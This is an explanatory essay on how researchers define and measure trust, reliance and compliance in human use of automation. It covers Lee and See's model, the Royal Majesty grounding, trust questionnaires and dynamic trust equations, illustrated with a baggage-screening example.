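# Reliance and compliance as measures of trust in automation

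## What trust, reliance and compliance mean when people work with automation

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine or program that does part of a task for them. Psychologists and engineers have studied it in earnest since the 1980s, in pilots, plant operators, drivers and others who supervise machines as part of their job. Researchers cannot observe the attitude directly, so many of them infer it from whether people leave the task to the machine, act on its alarms and take its advice.

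At an airport checkpoint, for example, a baggage screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag, and a software aid draws a box around anything that resembles a weapon. The screener then sends the bag for a hand search or lets it through. A supervisor could ask what the screener thinks of the aid, what the screener does when a box appears or fails to appear, and how often the aid is right. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same. A screener who thinks the aid is useless may still send every boxed bag for a hand search because the airport's rules require it. Another screener may give up on a very good aid after a morning of false alarms. A software update may improve the aid without anyone at the checkpoint noticing.

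### Attitude, behaviour and capability

Most later work takes its definitions from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The screening aid, an autopilot and an AI system that recommends a diagnosis all fit this description. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether machine or human, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Defining trust as an attitude separates it from the screener's behaviour, which other factors such as workload also influence.

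Uncertainty and vulnerability are essential to that definition. The screener cannot know what is in a closed bag, and a missed knife may hurt someone. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, argue that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control replace trust. If the screener opened every bag anyway, they would have little need to trust the aid.

The aid's trustworthiness is how good it is for the screener's purposes, regardless of what the screener believes about it. The screener's belief is *perceived* trustworthiness, which many questionnaires measure. Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

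Reliance has a broad and a narrow meaning. Broadly, people rely on a system whenever they let its action or output replace their own. In the narrow sense, which comes from work on alarms, people rely on an alarm system by not acting when it is silent or reports that all is well. Compliance is acting in response to a system's alarm, recommendation or request. For example, a screener complies by searching a bag because the aid has drawn a box around something in the image, and relies on the aid in the narrow sense by passing an unboxed bag without studying the image. Some authors call the two together "dependence". The distinction matters because complying with a false alarm wastes a few minutes and annoys a passenger, while relying on the aid when it has missed a weapon can let that weapon onto an aircraft.

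### Misuse, disuse and two accidents

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it, and it may encourage both misuse and disuse.

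False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target is. Suppose one bag in 10,000 holds a weapon, and the aid boxes 99 percent of weapons but also 1 percent of harmless bags. In a million bags, it would box 99 of the 100 weapons and about 10,000 harmless bags. Roughly one box in a hundred would mark a real weapon, and a screener who learns this from experience may start to wave boxed bags through. Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

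Lee and See use two accidents to illustrate misuse. In one, on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the first hour or so of the voyage, when the cable to the satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The crew did not notice for more than 34 hours according to the NTSB, or 24 hours according to Lee and See.

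The officers had several chances to catch the error. The receiver displayed codes that marked the change of mode. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same receiver, so the plot could not reveal the error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, was available on the bridge and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but once both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings, they matched and the alarm never sounded. The NTSB thought the crew probably took that silence as a sign that the GPS was working. This was reliance in the narrow sense, and it contributed to about $7 million in damage and lost revenue, though nobody was hurt.

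It is harder to establish whether the officers also trusted the GPS. The NTSB named overreliance in its finding of probable cause, alongside inadequate training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. It made only a tentative claim about trust, suggesting that after three and a half years of dependable GPS the officers "may have believed" that a second source of position was unnecessary. Ignorance would explain some of the same behaviour. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the NTSB observed that the owner had bought none of the manufacturer's training and that the officers lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. People who do not know that a device can fail in a particular way will not look for that failure, however much or little they trust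 it. The second officer also told the master that he had seen a buoy he had not seen, which is hard to explain by trust in a GPS receiver alone.

Lee and See describe the other accident in a single sentence, which says that pilots of an Airbus A320, trusting the autopilot's ability, failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They present trust as the explanation, but pilots who misread what the autopilot was doing, or understood it a few seconds too late, would also have failed to take control in time. In both accidents, people left a task to automation when they should have taken it back, but we would need further evidence to infer their state of mind from that.

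The field's vocabulary can obscure the same step from behavior to attitude. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuum from reluctance to use reliable automation to misuse, and calls these ends undertrust and overtrust. Its advice that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible is sound. But reluctance and misuse are behaviors, while undertrust and overtrust are attitudes, and a driver can misuse a system without overtrusting it, for instance out of exhaustion.

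### Trust as a latent variable

Kohn and colleagues report that researchers commonly treat trust as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from things they can observe. Intelligence, for example, is inferred from test answers, which also depend on schooling, sleep and luck. Walker and colleagues likewise write that the level of trust is hidden, while its behavioural outcomes, such as reliance, are observable.

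Trust is hard to measure partly because it is a mental state. It draws on feeling and analogy as well as reasoning, and it changes while a person works with the system, especially after the system surprises them. It may also be specific to a task, so a screener might trust the aid to detect handguns but not ceramic knives. A single score taken at the end of a shift would hide this variation.

Kohn and colleagues found 16 types of measure based on asking people about their trust, nine based on recording what people do and four based on reading signals from the body. They use Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations to describe what each type captures. Trust itself is only one of the model's six components. The others include how trustworthy the partner seems, the person's general propensity to trust, the risk they perceive and the risks they then take.

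### Questionnaires

Self-report is the most common type of trust measure and the most direct, since the researcher asks people about their trust. Depending on the wording, the answers reflect a person's general propensity to trust, their view of how trustworthy a particular system is, or their trust in that system. Many questionnaires mix these in a single score labeled "trust".

The most frequently used questionnaire with a traceable source is a twelve-item checklist. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built it from the meanings of words because earlier questionnaires had started from their authors' theories. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped pick out words connected with trust. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words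 for automated systems, some for other people and some for trust in general. Another step had 30 people each rate the similarity of 435 pairs, formed from 30 of the words. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, produced the groups of words on which the twelve statements were based.

A respondent rates statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "I can trust the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, so a researcher who wants a single trust score has to reverse those answers, turning a 2 into a 6, before combining them with the rest. The justification for a single score is Jian and colleagues' conclusion that trust and distrust are opposites. They concluded this because words rated as close to trust were rated as far from distrust, with correlations of about −0.95.

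That conclusion is open to question because it rests on how people rate words. A person can hold two attitudes at once even when the words for them are opposites. The screener, for example, may be confident that the aid finds guns and still be wary of it. Kohn and colleagues cite later studies in which trust and distrust behaved as separate factors. They also report that the checklist is less sensitive than some other scales and is biased towards positive answers.

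Other weaknesses apply to all self-report measures. A questionnaire interrupts the task, so researchers give it rarely and miss what happens in between. If they wait until the end, they depend on participants' memory. People may also judge their own trust poorly. The most common instrument, ahead of the checklist, is a scale that researchers made up for their own study, often a single unvalidated question.

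### Behaviour and bodily signals

Behavioural measures avoid the interruption. The screener's terminal can log every box, every search and every bag let through without the screener noticing. Besides compliance and reliance, Kohn and colleagues list delegation (handing a task over), intervention (taking it back), verification (checking the system's work), the time people take to decide or react, the joint performance of person and machine, and the money people stake on a partner in an economic game. A quick decision to follow advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to an event that the automation should have handled, on the theory that the operator had stopped preparing for it. Evidence for the reaction-time measure is mixed.

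The main weakness of behavioural measures of trust is that trust is only one cause of behaviour. A screener with a long queue may let unboxed bags through for lack of time, and one on a quiet night shift may check everything out of boredom. Perceived risk matters too, since people tend to rely on themselves when the stakes are high. Kohn and colleagues therefore classify most of these measures as risk-taking in the six-part model, and they write that strictly speaking these are not measures of trust, although they are commonly called that. Psychologists call inferring a cause from an act an inverse problem, and it has no unique solution when several causes produce the same act.

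Physiological measures include eye tracking, skin conductance, heart rate and recordings of brain activity. They can give a continuous reading that does not depend on what people are willing or able to report. Eye tracking is the best established. Researchers infer less trust the more often a person looks at what the automation is doing, so the measure is closely related to verification. The other signals are harder to interpret. Sweat and heart rate respond to stress and effort from any source, and a screener's pulse may rise because of the aid or because of an argument with a passenger. The equipment is specialised, and the researcher must predict beforehand how the signal should change with trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance and heart-rate variability as primary measures for now.

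No measure of trust is perfect, so researchers check one kind against another, which makes the validation circular. Jian and colleagues proposed validating their checklist by making a system worse and seeing whether people's ratings fell along with their use of it. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a validated questionnaire, to confirm that the behaviour reflects trust. Agreement gives both measures some support, but when they disagree, researchers can't tell from the measures alone which one is wrong.

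Often there is no questionnaire to compare with behaviour. The checkpoint logged the boxes, searches and bags let through, but nobody questioned the screener. What can we conclude about the screener's trust from that behaviour alone?

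## How Lee and See's model connects attitude to reliance

Inferring the screener's trust from the checkpoint's log requires an account of how trust leads to behaviour. The usual one is the conceptual model in Lee and See's 2004 review, which McGrath, Duenser and colleagues rank among the earliest and most influential work on trust in automated systems in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024). Lee and See wrote the review because research on trust and reliance had grown quickly and many of the findings seemed to conflict. Part of the trouble was that some researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to depend on someone, and others the result of doing so.

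### Rival definitions of trust

The psychologist Julian Rotter (1967) treated trust as the expectation that you can rely on other people's word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable. By this definition, a manager trusts an employee if the manager is willing to leave something important to the employee, whether or not the manager could monitor or control the work. Lee and See report that this was the most widely accepted definition when they wrote. Other authors, including the psychologist Morton Deutsch, went further and used "trust" for the state of vulnerability or risk that people enter by acting.

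Whether a person trusts an aid can depend on which of these definitions we use. Suppose our baggage screener expects the aid to catch weapons but studies every image anyway. If trust is an expectation, the screener trusts the aid. If trust is a willingness, it depends on whether the screener would be prepared to let an unboxed bag through without looking. If trust is something people show only by acting, the screener does not trust the aid.

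Mayer and colleagues had a good reason for not defining trust as expectation alone. If a boss always punishes employees who bring bad news, the employees can predict the punishment, and this makes them less willing to bring bad news. Lee and See's definition handles this case differently, because it concerns whether the other party will help, and these employees expect to be punished.

### From beliefs to behaviour

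To reconcile the definitions, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, which are evaluations of those beliefs that include some feeling. Attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, the screener may believe that the aid has found every test weapon this month, and so come to regard it as a dependable help. The screener then intends to pass unboxed bags without a close look, and does so.

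Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour. In their model, what Mayer and colleagues call trust is an intention, and what Deutsch calls trust comes last, with behaviour and its results. All of them describe something real, and they disagree partly about which stage to call trust.

Lee and See argue that calling an intention or a behaviour "trust" risks confusing the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and situation awareness (how well a person understands what is happening around them). For example, two screeners might be equally quick to pass bags that the aid hasn't marked, one because the aid seems excellent and the other because of exhaustion. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour would have to say that they trust the aid equally. A manager who believed this might respond to a missed weapon by retraining both screeners about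 the aid's limits, even though the exhausted one needed a break.

The framework comes from a field in which researchers had nearly given up on using attitudes to predict behaviour. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes the studies that led to this. In one, published in 1934, Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service at almost every hotel and restaurant. He later wrote to ask the same establishments whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all of those that replied said no, though the people who replied may not have been the ones who had served the couple. Another researcher measured students' attitudes to cheating, let them mark their own tests, and found almost no correlation between their attitudes and whether they cheated. A 1969 review of such studies concluded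 that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30.

Ajzen and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch in generality. A general attitude towards a person, institution or object correlates well with a pattern of behaviour over many occasions, but poorly with any single act. To predict a single act, researchers need to measure the person's attitude towards that act, perception of what others expect, and sense of control over the act.

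This is a problem for Lee and See's model, because trust in the aid is an attitude towards an object. By Ajzen and colleagues' reasoning, it should predict how often the screener passes unboxed bags over a month much better than it predicts what the screener does with the next bag. To predict that, we would want to know how the screener feels about passing the next bag unexamined, which they might dislike doing however good the aid is. Lee and See could reply that trust combines with other attitudes, such as perceived risk, before an intention forms, and that together these come close to an attitude towards the act. I think that reply is mostly right, but it means that trust alone is not the attitude the borrowed framework needs at the point where an intention forms.

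### The four steps of the model

Lee and See turn the chain into a diagram with four steps. Different factors enter at each one.

| Step | What happens | What else enters |
|---|---|---|
| Belief formation | The person takes in information about the automation | Reputation, gossip, interface features |
| Trust evolution | The person's trust forms and changes | Organisational structure, cultural differences, predisposition to trust |
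| Intention formation | Trust combines with other attitudes into an intention to rely or not | Workload, exploratory behaviour, effort to engage the automation, perceived risk, self-confidence |
| Reliance action | The person acts on the intention, or fails to | Time constraints, configuration errors |

Factors that arise during belief formation and trust evolution can leave trust poorly matched to the automation's abilities. Other factors, which arise during intention formation and action, can lead people to rely on the automation more or less than their trust in it would suggest. A screener may therefore pass a bag that a poor aid has cleared because they trust the aid too much, or despite trusting it very little.

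The diagram also has an arrow from reliance back to the automation, because people learn about a system by using it. We will first follow the four steps in one direction, without this feedback.

### What people base their trust on

Lee and See group the information behind trust into three bases, which Lee had identified in earlier work with Neville Moray:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including its record so far. The screener may know that the aid found nine of the last ten test weapons.
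- **Process** is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. If the aid looks for dense objects with certain outlines, the screener may expect it to struggle with a bag full of kitchen equipment.
- **Purpose** is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. An aid built to find guns and knives may be no use for finding drugs.

Performance, process and purpose correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues think people look for in each other. McGrath and colleagues explain that Lee and See changed the terms because the originals have uniquely human implications. Benevolence arguably requires intentions, which automation lacks, so judgements about its purpose serve as judgements about its designer.

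People also infer one kind of information from another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound method, and if they understand the method, they can predict performance in cases they have not seen. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one. This may be why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

Lee and See conclude that people base their trust in automation on whatever information they have, so trust need not start with performance and progress to purpose. A new screener, for example, may trust an aid because of the training material, before having seen it miss anything. Bonnie Muir had predicted that trust in automation would develop in roughly the order it is supposed to between couples, from predictability to faith. When she and Moray tested this, however, operators who had read a description of the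 automation's purpose had faith in it early, and predictability became important only later.

### Reasoning, comparison and feeling

Lee and See describe three ways in which people turn this information into trust. In the analytic process, they reason from evidence, for example by estimating from past results how likely an unboxed bag is to be safe. The analogical process takes less effort. People assign a system to a familiar category and trust it as they trust other members of that category, much as they trust an unfamiliar engineer because engineers are trained and regulated. In the affective process, people respond emotionally when a system confirms or violates their expectations, for example with alarm when the aid misses a test gun.

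Lee and See give emotion the most influence, and they think it affects reasoning more than reasoning affects it. Their evidence comes partly from neurology. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain could still reason but made poor decisions in a gambling task, apparently because they lacked the normal emotional responses. Healthy participants' skin conductance changed before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could explicitly recognise them as risky. These findings make it plausible that emotion guides reliance on automation, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a gambling task rather than from people using automation.

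More direct evidence shows that people respond to information that has little to do with a system's capability. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to warnings. In one experiment, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted that effect, although the alarms were no better than before. In another, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures. Such studies mostly measured responses to a system rather than trust itself, so they support the whole path from information to reliance better than they support any one step in it.

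People who are generally more trusting don't necessarily misuse automation more, though we might expect them to. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they say this needs further investigation. At the very least, we cannot infer a person's trust in a particular system from their general willingness to trust.

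### Where reliance departs from trust

When the screener forms an intention, trust is one consideration among several, and self-confidence is especially important. People who are confident in their own ability and distrust the automation tend to keep control, while people with little self-confidence are more inclined to hand it over. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, the researchers based the automation's performance on the participants' own behaviour so that the two were exactly equally good, but participants still had more confidence in themselves.

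Other considerations can have the same effect even when the system seems just as good as before. Operators sometimes deliberately let performance suffer to find out how the automation behaves. They may also leave a trusted system off because setting it up would take more effort than doing the task by hand.

Lee and See's list of factors in intention formation does not include rules or other people's expectations, although Ajzen and colleagues count social norms among the main influences on intentions. Lee and See do discuss organisations and culture, but mostly as influences on trust. Their diagram would need an extra entry to account for a screener who searches every boxed bag only because the airport requires it.

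Workload and self-confidence may also affect trust itself. McGrath and colleagues describe Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which extends Lee and See's and divides trust into three forms. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, learned trust comes from experience of a system's performance, and situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk and self-confidence. If a screener starts passing bags faster during a rush, Lee and See's diagram suggests that reliance has risen while trust may have stayed the same, whereas in Hoff and Bashir's model trust may have risen too. Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by varying the workload, keeping the aid the same, and asking the screener about trust each time.

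Even a firm intention may not lead to the intended action. In Lee and See's example, an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but does not have time to engage it. For this reason, some researchers have proposed giving automation the final authority over certain urgent decisions. Configuration errors can also get in the way, as when a person selects the wrong mode and gets a different kind of help than they wanted, or none.

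The model includes so many factors that it can explain almost any mismatch between trust and reliance after the fact. If people trust a system but do not use it, perhaps they were self-confident or busy, or pressed the wrong button. The diagram does not weight the factors, so by itself it yields few testable predictions. Researchers can get more by measuring the factors other than trust or holding them constant. For instance, if workload, stakes and self-confidence stay the same and trust falls, reliance should usually fall too.

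Lee and See expect trust to affect reliance most when a system is complex and imperfect, circumstances are changing, and nobody can evaluate all the options. When people can follow a simple procedure to decide what to do, trust may make little difference.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The model is meant to help people rely on automation appropriately, so Lee and See also describe how well trust fits a system, using resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a screener works with three versions of the aid, which catch 95, 80 and 60 percent of test weapons, and rates trust in them at 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 out of 7. The ratings are in the right order, but they differ only slightly despite large differences in capability, so resolution is poor.

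Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. The screener who trusts the aid with handguns but not ceramic knives shows high functional specificity. With high temporal specificity, trust follows short-term changes in capability, such as an hour of poor performance after a software update. There is some evidence that people can achieve functional specificity. In simulated plants, operators lost trust in a controller that had developed a fault, but not in similar controllers that worked independently.

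Calibration is hard to test because trust and capability have to be on the same scale. There is no obvious way to decide whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is right for an aid that catches 80 percent of weapons. Researchers can often test resolution and specificity more simply, by changing the system and seeing whether trust changes with it.

A system's capability depends on how predictable its errors are as well as how large they are. Lee and See report that small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error did. The lower trust may be quite reasonable, because an operator can correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high but not for one whose error changes each time. It looks like poor calibration if we count only the size of the error. Studies have also found that trust drops sharply below different levels of reliability, including 90,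 70 and 60 percent, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold applies to all systems.

Lee and See agree that designers should not simply maximise trust. They raise the possibility that simpler, less capable automation could sometimes produce better results than a more capable system, because people could more easily judge when to rely on it.

### One screener, one bag

We can now follow the screener through all four steps. On Monday, the screener starts work at a checkpoint with a new aid and reads in the training material that its designers built it to find guns and knives. During the week, the aid draws a box around all four test weapons that supervisors slip into the queue. A colleague mentions that it often misses things under laptops. The screener now has beliefs about the aid's purpose and performance, and a belief about its weaknesses based on hearsay.

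These beliefs turn into trust. The screener can reason that four successes in four tests is a good start but a small sample. The aid also resembles one that worked well at the screener's last airport, and each successful test brings some relief. By Friday the screener generally trusts the aid a good deal, but not when a bag contains a laptop. If the colleague was right, this trust is well-calibrated and has high functional specificity. Otherwise, the screener distrusts the aid in a situation where it works well.

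On Friday evening a bag with a laptop comes through and the aid draws no box. The screener has little trust in the aid for this bag, is confident about reading X-ray images, and has just seen a security notice that makes the risk seem higher than usual. For these reasons, the screener intends to study the image. But the queue has reached the door, a supervisor restarts the belt, and the bag is gone before the screener can look at it properly.

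In the log, the unboxed bag that went through in two seconds looks exactly like reliance in the narrow sense, although the screener distrusted the aid's silence and had decided to ignore it. Conversely, on Saturday the screener may be happy to leave a bag of clothes to the aid but have to check it by hand because someone has put the terminal in the wrong mode.

### Can people trust something that has no intentions?

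Much of the research behind the model concerns trust between people, and Lee and See had doubts about applying it to machines. Loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and automation has neither. Trust between people is also often mutual. Each person knows that the other is forming an opinion of them and may behave well to earn their trust, whereas the screening aid is unaware of the screener's opinion.

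Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to cases where the trusting person perceives the other party as acting "with volition". In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party in the relationship. Under this definition, people can trust a screening aid only if they perceive it as acting with volition, as a colleague does.

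*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes some philosophers' argument that real trust depends on capacities such as goodwill or a response to commitments. According to these philosophers, we can rely on a chair or an AI system, but it makes no sense to trust either.

Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute intentions to a machine anyway, especially if it speaks. Everett and colleagues also separate what AI is from how people treat it. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People therefore distinguish AI systems from the moon, but they may not feel towards an AI system what they feel towards a friend.

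Even if the philosophers are right, I don't think the model fails. The screener still has some attitude about whether the aid will help, and that attitude affects whether the screener relies on the aid. We could call that attitude "confidence" and keep all four steps. But we could not assume that everything researchers have learned about trust between people also holds for confidence in machines.

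An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See discuss, suggests that trust in automation resembles trust in people in some ways but not others. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but was in fact the same controller. Trust fell quickly after poor performance whichever partner people thought they had. People who believed that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand control to the supposed human, but not to the automation. Trust was also more strongly related to delegation when participants believed their partner was a machine. A possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain responsible themselves when they use a machine.

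This last result supports Lee and See's model. The lack of a social relationship may remove some of the other reasons people have for delegating, and so make the link between trust and reliance tighter. This may change as machines become more social. Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI systems by whether they seem ethical and sincere as well as by whether they work, and note that people distrust autonomous weapons largely on moral grounds. Benevolence and integrity, which Lee and See replaced with more mechanical terms, may therefore be relevant to machines too.

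### Trust as both an attitude and an intention

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) propose changing the model's vocabulary. They describe drivers who say they trust their navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but then stay on their usual road. Lee and See would say that these drivers trust the system but do not rely on it. Wisniewski and colleagues say that the drivers express trust as an attitude but do not show it as an intention. They want to keep both concepts, and to call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" where "trust" alone would cause confusion.

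In their model, a person compares the gains and losses they expect from using a system (perceived trustworthiness) with those they expect from doing without it (perceived risk). The comparison leads to a yes-or-no decision to trust. This decision is separate from use because a configuration error, for example, can stop someone from using a system they have decided to trust.

The main advantage of this approach is that it always takes into account the alternative to relying on the aid. Suppose a screener knows that the aid classifies 80 percent of difficult bags correctly. Working alone, the screener would get 90 percent right but expects to get only 70 percent right. The screener therefore defers to the aid and does worse than they would alone, even though their view of the aid is accurate.

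Wisniewski and colleagues use a similar case to criticise definitions of appropriate trust that only compare perceived trustworthiness with actual trustworthiness. They instead define appropriate trust as choosing to use a system that really is the better option. Their criticism applies to Lee and See's diagram of calibration, which describes trust that matches capability as "leading to appropriate use". In the text, however, Lee and See write that inappropriate reliance depends only "in part" on a mismatch between trust and capability. Their model can also explain the screener's mistake as misplaced self-doubt rather than inappropriate trust, because it includes self-confidence as a factor when people form an intention to rely.

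The proposal has its own problems. "Perceived risk" has to cover self-confidence, workload and the effort of using the system, which are distinct factors that need different remedies. The proposal also matches Mayer and colleagues' model less closely than it seems to. Mayer and colleagues put perceived risk after trust, between the willingness to be vulnerable and the act of taking a risk. A manager could trust an employee and still decide that a particular account was too important to hand over. Wisniewski and colleagues put perceived risk one step earlier, so that it helps determine whether the manager trusts the employee at all. Mayer and colleagues at one point call the willingness itself an "attitude", so even the supposed source of the definition of trust as an intention is not entirely consistent.

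Readers of the experimental literature may find the same result described in conflicting ways. Suppose that raising the stakes makes people less willing to use a system, while their opinion of it stays the same. Wisniewski and colleagues would report that trust fell, and Lee and See would report that it did not change.

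## How trust and reliance change each other over time

Lee and See's model is a closed loop because an arrow runs from reliance back to the automation. How people use a system determines what they see of it, which changes their trust and affects how they use it next. People who distrust a system are unlikely to use it, so they learn little about it and have little reason to change their minds, while those who rely on it may see it succeed and come to trust it more.

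### What people can observe

The feedback between trust and reliance depends on whether people can observe the automation's performance without relying on it. Lee and See compare a controller that runs a pump with an aid that marks possible targets on a display. An operator can see how well the controller works only while it is running the pump. If the operator switches it off after a fault and a technician repairs it overnight, the operator will see no sign of the repair until they switch the controller back on. The target-cueing aid keeps marking targets whether or not anyone acts on them, so a viewer who has stopped trusting it can still notice that its marks have become accurate.

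Heavy reliance on an aid can hide its faults, much as disuse hides repairs. The baggage-screening aid, like the target-cueing aid, shows its markings whatever the user does, but the screener learns whether a box was right only if someone opens the bag, and can catch a missed weapon only by studying an image that the aid left unmarked. A screener who waves boxed bags through will therefore not find out that false alarms have become rarer, and one who passes unboxed bags without looking will not find out about the misses. Lee and See similarly argue that people may check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can go on growing despite occasional faults.

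### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated pasteurisation plants, in which operators heat juice or milk and can run parts of the process automatically or by hand. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two such experiments. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance.

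Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, replicated the milk plant tasks with a reprogrammed simulation, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Failures had relatively small effects on trust, less than in the earlier work, and error-free experience afterwards could restore lost trust. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, whereas Muir and Moray had found that faith was important early on. The samples were too small to establish either pattern firmly.

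*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiment, in which participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater for 60 trials over three days, and could set each device to automatic or manual. The first ten trials were training. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Participants' trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

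Lee and Moray first tried to predict trust from the current fault and the current output alone. They then added the previous trial, which gave the following equation, as Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, set it out (with the products of coefficients multiplied out here):

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × output now − 0.013 × previous output

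Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, and output is a percentage of the best possible performance. The fault term is a code from 1 to 4, where 3 means that a pump misses its setting by about 30 percent on average.

If such a fault appears while output stays the same, trust falls by 2.2 points on the first trial. If the fault continues, trust is 2.6 points below its old level on the second trial and 2.8 on the third, and levels off at 3.1 below. If the fault lasts only one trial, trust is 0.4 points below its old level on the next trial and 0.2 on the one after. Real faults usually cut output too, which lowers trust further.

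Adding data from two or three trials back did not improve the equation's fit. The operators' previous trust already reflected earlier faults, so this doesn't mean they had forgotten them. The result may also be specific to the participants, who were inexperienced. Raeth and Reising, who adapted the equation for fighter pilots, assumed that experienced pilots draw on a longer history and so react less sharply to a single failure. They simulated the effects of this assumption but did not test it on pilots.

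The equation also has no term for whether the operator was using the pump, although Lee and See think trust may not have fully recovered in this experiment because an unused controller is difficult to observe. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object that the equation does not explain why the influences on trust should simply add together, and that it needs measures of fault and performance that may not be available in other tasks.

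### Trust as a first-order process

A simpler equation captures the main idea. On each trial, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way from where it is towards the level that the system's present behaviour would eventually produce:

new trust = old trust + fraction × (target level − old trust)

Engineers call this a first-order process. Suppose trust is a number from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.9. A fault lowers the target level to 0.5, and one fifth of the remaining gap closes on each trial. The gap is 0.4 at first, so trust falls by 0.08 to 0.82 on the first trial. The gap is then 0.32, so trust falls to 0.756 on the second trial, and it reaches 0.705 on the third. Each step is smaller than the last, and half the original gap closes in about three trials.

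Suppose a technician repairs the fault after the third trial, and the target level returns to 0.9. Trust climbs to 0.744, 0.775 and 0.800 over the next three trials. Trust is lower on the first trial after the repair (0.744) than it was on the second trial with the fault (0.756). Researchers call this lag "inertia". In Lee and See's terms, a larger fraction means higher temporal specificity. When the fraction is small, people may keep relying on a machine after it has failed and keep avoiding it after it has been repaired.

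Failures change trust more than successes do, so one fixed fraction is too simple to describe both changes. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 participants and far more failures than earlier experiments had used. Participants studied a series of pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, tried to pick out the one they had seen from a pair. They made an initial choice, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it.

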